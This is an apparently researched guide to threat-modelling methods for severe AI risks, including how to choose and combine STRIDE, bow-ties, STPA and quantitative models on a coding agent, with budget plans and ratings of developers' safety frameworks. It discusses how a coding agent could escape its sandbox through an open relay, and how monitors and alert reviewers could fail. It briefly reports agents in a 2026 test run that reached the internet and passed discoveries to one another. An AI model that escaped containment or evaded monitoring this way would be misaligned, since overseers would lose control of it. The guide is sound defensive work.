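| Checklist (STRIDE, ATT&CK) | What could go wrong with each part? | Data-flow diagram | Basic security knowledge | List of threats | Low | Harm through permitted use |
| Search by aspect | What could this AI system do, through skill or clumsiness? | Lists of capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of harm | Knowledge of AI and of the area of harm | Pathways with broad ratings | Medium | Combinations that nobody pursues |
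| FMEA | What happens if this part fails? | Parts list, failure records | Knowledge of the parts | Ranked table of failures | Medium | Harms that need several faults, or none |
| Trees and bow-ties | Which events together cause the harm? | A chosen harm or first event | Simple logic | Paths, cut sets, missing safeguards | Low to medium | Gradual harms, unnoticed shared causes |
| STPA | How could the people and programs in charge fail to keep control? | Who gives orders and who gets feedback | Training in the method | Unsafe actions and their causes | High | How likely each scenario is |
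| FRAM | How could normal work become dangerous? | Observation of daily work | Training in the method | Patterns of drift | High | Deliberate evasion |
| Quantitative scenario model | How much harm per year, and how much does AI add? | Baseline data, test scores, expert estimates | Statistics, running expert panels | Range of losses | Very high | Scenarios left out |
| Bayesian network | How does new evidence change the risk? | Causes and conditional probabilities | Probability modelling | Probabilities that analysts can update | High | Feedback loops, missing variables |

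Koessler and Schuett began their 2023 review with an international standard and the practices of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They kept ten of more than 100 techniques, dropping those that suit only business risks or neglect rare, extreme events, and many developed for hardware reliability. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, Delphi panels and risk matrices (grids of likelihood against consequence). They advised companies examining safeguards to start with bow-ties and use STPA to expand on complex issues, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply.

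Carlucci and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice for their coding agent in 2026. They set aside bow-ties, fault trees and event trees, which trace harm to the failure of individual parts and need a clear triggering event. They also set aside the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which suits processes with well-defined steps and no adversary. They rejected quantitative modelling partly because the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control is zero.

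Much of this disagreement comes from the scenarios each team had in mind. A bow-tie works well for the theft of customer records, and takes an afternoon, because that scenario has a definite central event, such as the agent reaching the internet. It would add little for permission rules that weaken over months, since there is no such event. A company should choose a method for each scenario instead of one for the whole organisation.

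Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AI company then seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They added that companies should reconsider if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems. The exclusion now looks out of date, because reviewing alerts has become that kind of task. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call team advised that there was no need to stop a test run in which agents had already found a way to the internet.

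### What comparative experiments have found

Researchers have tested several of these methods on ordinary software and safety equipment. None of the studies below involved severe AI harms, so they provide evidence about how people use the methods but only indirect evidence about AI risk.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students using STRIDE over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a news publisher's online system from about 50 pages of documentation. The other 16 later analysed a similar system that already had some security controls. The students did not find STRIDE hard to learn, but the work took a fairly long time and they missed many threats. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have missed fewer.

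Missed threats are the most important result for severe harms, because a false alarm takes up an hour of somebody's time while a missed threat may have far worse consequences. They are also the hardest to measure, since researchers need a complete list of threats to compare against. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared going through a diagram element by element with going through it interaction by interaction. It measured productivity and precision (the share of reported threats that were correct), but not how many threats participants overlooked. A team that found only three of 20 real threats and reported no false ones would have perfect precision.

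Professionals may behave differently from students. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed industrial experts using STRIDE, which rates risks late in the analysis, and a variant that considers risk first. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The team found no difference in productivity, so the risk-first group may have found more high-priority threats because it worked for longer. For severe harms, the risk-first approach seems the better use of time, provided the analysts can recognise a severe threat before examining it.

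In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and the students analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students rated the three methods about equally for ease of use and understandability. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time.

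This is modest evidence in favour of STPA. The study measured effectiveness by counting different requirements, so a trivial requirement counted as much as one that prevents a crash. The students also had little experience, and the extra time might shrink with practice. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner mention an earlier comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA found hazards that the aviation industry's usual process had omitted, but Leveson, who developed STPA, led that comparison. Koessler and Schuett cite a more cautious view, that STPA may identify different causes rather than additional ones. If so, a company that replaced its fault trees with STPA would find some new causes but miss others, and would do better to use both methods on its worst scenarios.

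### Language models as assistants

A language model can list threats in seconds, which makes it attractive to a company with two analysts. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models could sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. It compared 52 configurations that varied in model size, specialist training, prompt wording and the method for selecting output words. Larger models usually did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling, and some answers were invalid.

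Sorting threats is only a small part of threat modelling. Noticing that the coding agent's relay is open matters much more than deciding whether it counts as elevation of privilege or information disclosure. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well language models can discover threats. Some of the eight models were also small, so the largest current models might do better.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models to generate STPA scenarios, to help check findings against source documents, and to suggest how ordinary variation in one activity might affect another. The team treats the suggestions as candidates. People can quickly reject a bad suggestion, but reading the model's list won't show them what it left out, so analysts should write their own list first.

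The company also needs to choose the assistant carefully. A list of the company's weaknesses would help an intruder, so it should check where the assistant's provider stores the text. If the coding agent runs on the same model as the assistant, the company is letting that model influence the design of its own restrictions. Choosing an assistant that runs on another developer's model avoids the most direct form of this problem.

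### Connecting the outputs

The findings from each method can be used in the next. The STRIDE table for the coding agent listed six findings, and a fault tree for the theft uses three of them: the open relay, the readable password and the cloud account that accepts that password from anyone. The tree also needs two events that were not in the table, the agent trying to get out and the safeguards missing the attempt.

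The second of these events is vague, so the analyst uses STPA to break it down into specific causes. Staff might never see the alert, or might see it 30 minutes later, when the records have gone. Cutting off the relay might also silence the alarm. The analyst adds these causes to the tree under an OR gate, which may reveal new minimal cut sets. The analyst also records any assumptions, such as that the relay carries only packages, in the assumption register. This takes discipline because practitioners usually leave such assumptions implicit, as *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) observes.

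The analyst adds numbers last, and only for steps that could change a decision. Deleting the password file takes a few minutes and breaks both original cut sets, so the company should do it without estimating anything. Hiring staff to answer alerts at night is expensive, and whether it helps depends on how long alerts and thefts take, so both times are worth measuring. The number of criminals who might buy the records affects neither decision, so the analyst can leave it blank.

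### Several models instead of one

The September 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues describes an emerging view among its 22 experts that the field should expect to need several risk models, partly because different decisions require different models. Analysts judging whether a risk has crossed a limit need a model that is clear near that limit. Analysts choosing between safeguards need one that traces causes closely enough to show what each safeguard changes. A single model built for both purposes may distort one of the answers.

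The other reason is uncertainty about the structure of any model. If models with different assumptions give similar results, analysts can be more confident in them. If the results differ, the analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Suppose three models of the coding agent give these invented annual figures:

| Model | Present loss | Saved by removing passwords | Saved by faster alerts | Saved by weekly relay tests |
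|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Expert panel | $10 million | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Bayesian network | $0.4 million | $0.3 million | $0.1 million | $0.05 million |

The loss estimates differ by a factor of 25, but all three models rank the repairs in the same order. If the repairs cost about the same and the company can afford one this month, that ranking is enough to choose by, and the company should remove the passwords.

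Ranking is not enough to decide whether to run the agent at all or whether a repair is worth its price. If the company tolerates a loss of up to $1 million a year, the risk is above the limit according to the event tree and the panel but below it according to the Bayesian network. If removing the passwords cost $0.5 million a year, it would pay for itself according to the event tree and the panel but not according to the Bayesian network. In either case, the company has to find out why the estimates differ. For example, the panel may have assumed an open network, while the Bayesian network includes a passed isolation test.

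Averaging the three losses is a poor substitute for that work. Their mean is about $4.1 million, most of which comes from the panel's figure. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where analysts weight each model by its past accuracy. Forecasters can check a model against the weather every day, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so any weights would be largely guesses. The workshop report leaves open how best to combine such results. Until there is a better method, a company should report all three figures.

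Threat models can also agree because they share a mistake. If all three treat each run as independent, none covers agents that pass discoveries to one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. One of the three should therefore come from people who did not see the others.

### Two people for two days

The first of three illustrative budgets is two people and two days. *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) quotes the four questions Shostack uses to sum up threat modelling: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. On this budget, the team needs to decide in advance what counts as good enough, because the work could easily go on for weeks.

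1. *First morning.* The pair agrees on the worst loss, draws the data-flow diagram from the real settings, and sends something other than a package request through the relay.
2. *First afternoon.* Each person separately goes through the diagram with STRIDE, an extra row for harm through permitted use, and the relevant parts of ATT&CK. They then compare lists.
3. *Second morning.* They draw one bow-tie for the worst loss and find the minimal cut sets on its left side.
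4. *Second afternoon.* They write the assumption register, assign an owner to each entry and test the cheapest repairs.

The pair can use their separate lists to estimate roughly how many threats they both missed. Suppose one person finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second person found six of the first person's 12, or half. If that person also found half of all the threats, there are 10 / 0.5 = 20. The pair has 16 different threats, so about four are missing. If only two threats were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, with 40 missing, and the second morning would be better spent searching for more threats than drawing.

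Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. Two people with the same checklist tend to find the same obvious threats, so the true number of missed threats is probably higher than the estimate.

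The output is a diagram, a list of threats, one bow-tie and a register of perhaps ten assumptions. The two methods leave out probabilities, control loops, slow changes in how people work, and harm to people outside the company unless that harm is the worst loss.

The pair stops after two days, or sooner if a tested repair breaks every cut set and the lists overlap heavily. If any cut sets remain, the company should assume the worst case for them. For the coding agent, that means keeping real records and working passwords away from it until somebody has more time.

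### A team for six weeks

Suppose the team has five people: two engineers, a security analyst, an alert reviewer, and someone who has used STPA. Six weeks is too short to analyse every control loop in a large company, since the Google pilot took two part-time engineers five months. The team should analyse only the few orders that matter most, such as stopping a run, cutting off the relay and changing a permission.

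| Week | Work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses, boundary and diagram; STRIDE and a search by aspect | Candidate threats, including clumsy mistakes by the agent |
| 2 | Fault trees or bow-ties for the three worst harms | Cut sets and missing safeguards |
| 3–4 | STPA of the chosen orders | Unsafe actions, their causes and testable requirements |
| 5 | Tests, and observation of people at work | Alert times, miss rates, signs of drift |
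| 6 | Estimates for the steps that could change a decision; outside review | Ranked repairs and an updated register |

The fifth week is where this budget adds most to the shorter one. Besides correlated control drift, Carlucci and colleagues identified three ways in which normal work can weaken control over a coding agent, and the team can design a quick check for each:

- *A new model arrives overnight.* The company has tuned its monitors to the old model, so they may suddenly fit badly. The team can run the new model in a copy of the sandbox with planted faults before anyone uses it for real work.
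- *The agent's explanation influences the reviewer.* A reviewer who first reads what the code is supposed to do tends to confirm it. The team can plant some bugs and compare how many reviewers catch with and without the explanation.
- *The agent's own work becomes the standard.* The agent reads existing code before writing more, so its habits gradually spread into the tests that should catch its mistakes. The team can keep a set of tests that only people write.

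These patterns are still unconfirmed in practice, so a check that finds nothing is a useful result too.

The team leaves out the number of outside attackers and any estimate of annual dollar losses. It can't observe drift directly in one week, but it can count existing exceptions to the permission rules and note how old they are.

To decide when to stop looking for scenarios, the team can count how many in a row need no repair beyond those already on its list. If 10% of the remaining scenarios needed a new repair, the chance of 30 in a row without one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so after such a run the team can be fairly confident that the true share is below 10%. This holds only if the team takes the scenarios in random order, and only for the kinds of scenario its methods produce. The team can stop refining an estimate once no plausible value would change the decision.

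### A developer with experts and incident data

A frontier developer with a permanent risk team, a panel of ten outside experts and two years of incident records can start by applying STECA to its internal rules, to check whether anyone has the authority to pause a model. It can then use STPA and FRAM, with access to staff and their logs. Next, it can build a quantitative model of the three to five worst scenarios to compare safeguards, and a simpler Bayesian network to help decide on a release. Workshop participants thought that a limit set in advance needs a simpler model that others can repeat.

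Threat modelling should begin before training, because a finished model could be stolen before the company has assessed its risks. Koessler and Schuett report a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

Jackson and colleagues warn that incident reports often omit which tools or abilities the AI system used, and that public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI without disclosing it, analysts will also find it harder to establish what attacks without AI look like. Estimating uplift may then require experiments with recruited participants, like the laboratory trial with novices.

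The developer can still test a model's predictions against its own records, for example by fitting the model to the first year and comparing its predictions with the second. Suppose the model predicts 12 out-of-scope attempts in a quarter and the logs contain 30. If the attempts were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be around 1 in 100,000, so the model would need revision. But if the agents shared a message board, one discovery could account for 20 of the 30, and the assumption of independence would be wrong rather than the average rate.

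Finding the right experts is difficult because few people know both the area of harm and how AI systems work in practice. The workshop participants considered skilled general forecasters a partial substitute but doubted whether they could judge highly technical steps. The developer could use forecasters for broad questions, such as how many groups will attempt an attack, and specialists for the technical steps.

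The output is a range of losses for each scenario, a ranking of safeguards, and a register of what would trigger an update. An outside organisation should also challenge the models. Workshop participants wanted a company to build the baseline models and independent evaluators to check them, with no organisation both advising and auditing the same company. Even with this budget, the developer leaves out any kind of attack or failure that nobody has imagined, and it should say so beside the numbers.

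The stopping rule can follow from the *value of information*, the amount by which better knowledge would improve a decision. Koessler and Schuett recommend considering it when choosing between cheap and expensive techniques. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it would prevent $10 million in losses and a 70% chance that it would prevent only $0.5 million. Buying it now has an expected net benefit of

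0.3 × $10 million + 0.7 × $0.5 million − $2 million = $1.35 million.

With perfect knowledge, the developer would buy the safeguard only in the first case, for an expected benefit of 0.3 × ($10 million − $2 million) = $2.4 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $1.05 million, and no study of this question should cost more. An expert panel for $200,000 is worth paying for if it provides at least a fifth of that value. The calculation is much less useful when the harm is many deaths or a permanent loss of control, because the result then depends mainly on the price someone puts on the harm. For those harms, the developer should decide beforehand how much evidence a release requires.

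### What developers publish

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they find, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored them for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken mainly from older high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

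On risk modelling alone, Meta scored highest with 41% and xAI came second with 31%. They were the only companies to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. For each catastrophic outcome, Meta's framework lists one or more scenarios that could produce it and the capabilities that would enable them. One outcome is an AI system carrying out an entire break-in without human help on a company network that has up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication.

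Meta's scenario is stated more clearly than most, partly because it names the target's defences, but it treats those defences as fixed. An AI system that could break into only badly defended networks would not reach this outcome, although attacks on thousands of small companies could do comparable damage. Analysts who use the scenario should also vary the target's defences.

A few of the 12 companies publish some of the scenarios in their risk models, but none publishes probability or severity scores, which correspond to the likelihoods and consequences in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. All 12 scored 10% or less on processes for finding new areas of risk. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. This suggests that most companies could improve their governance by copying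 each other, but that none has yet published a strong example of risk analysis.

The ratings have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge:

- They cover what a framework promises, not what the company does. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results.
- They reward the presence of a process, even if the process is badly designed.
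- The criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the ratings.
- SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

AI Lab Watch, which also considers published research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. An investor who wants to know whether a company is careful in general would learn more from AI Lab Watch's broader rating, while SaferAI's is more relevant to an analyst looking for published threat models.

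The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Carlucci and colleagues included version 3 among their public sources, though they did not score frameworks. Their STECA found that some responsibilities, including incident reporting, had no identified owner, which suggests that some of the gaps in published governance lasted into 2026.

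California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so every specific promise is one it could be fined for breaking. Workshop participants suggested legally protecting companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy. They also favoured sharing the general structure of a risk model widely while giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. The public could then check which scenarios a company had considered, and an auditor could check the numbers.
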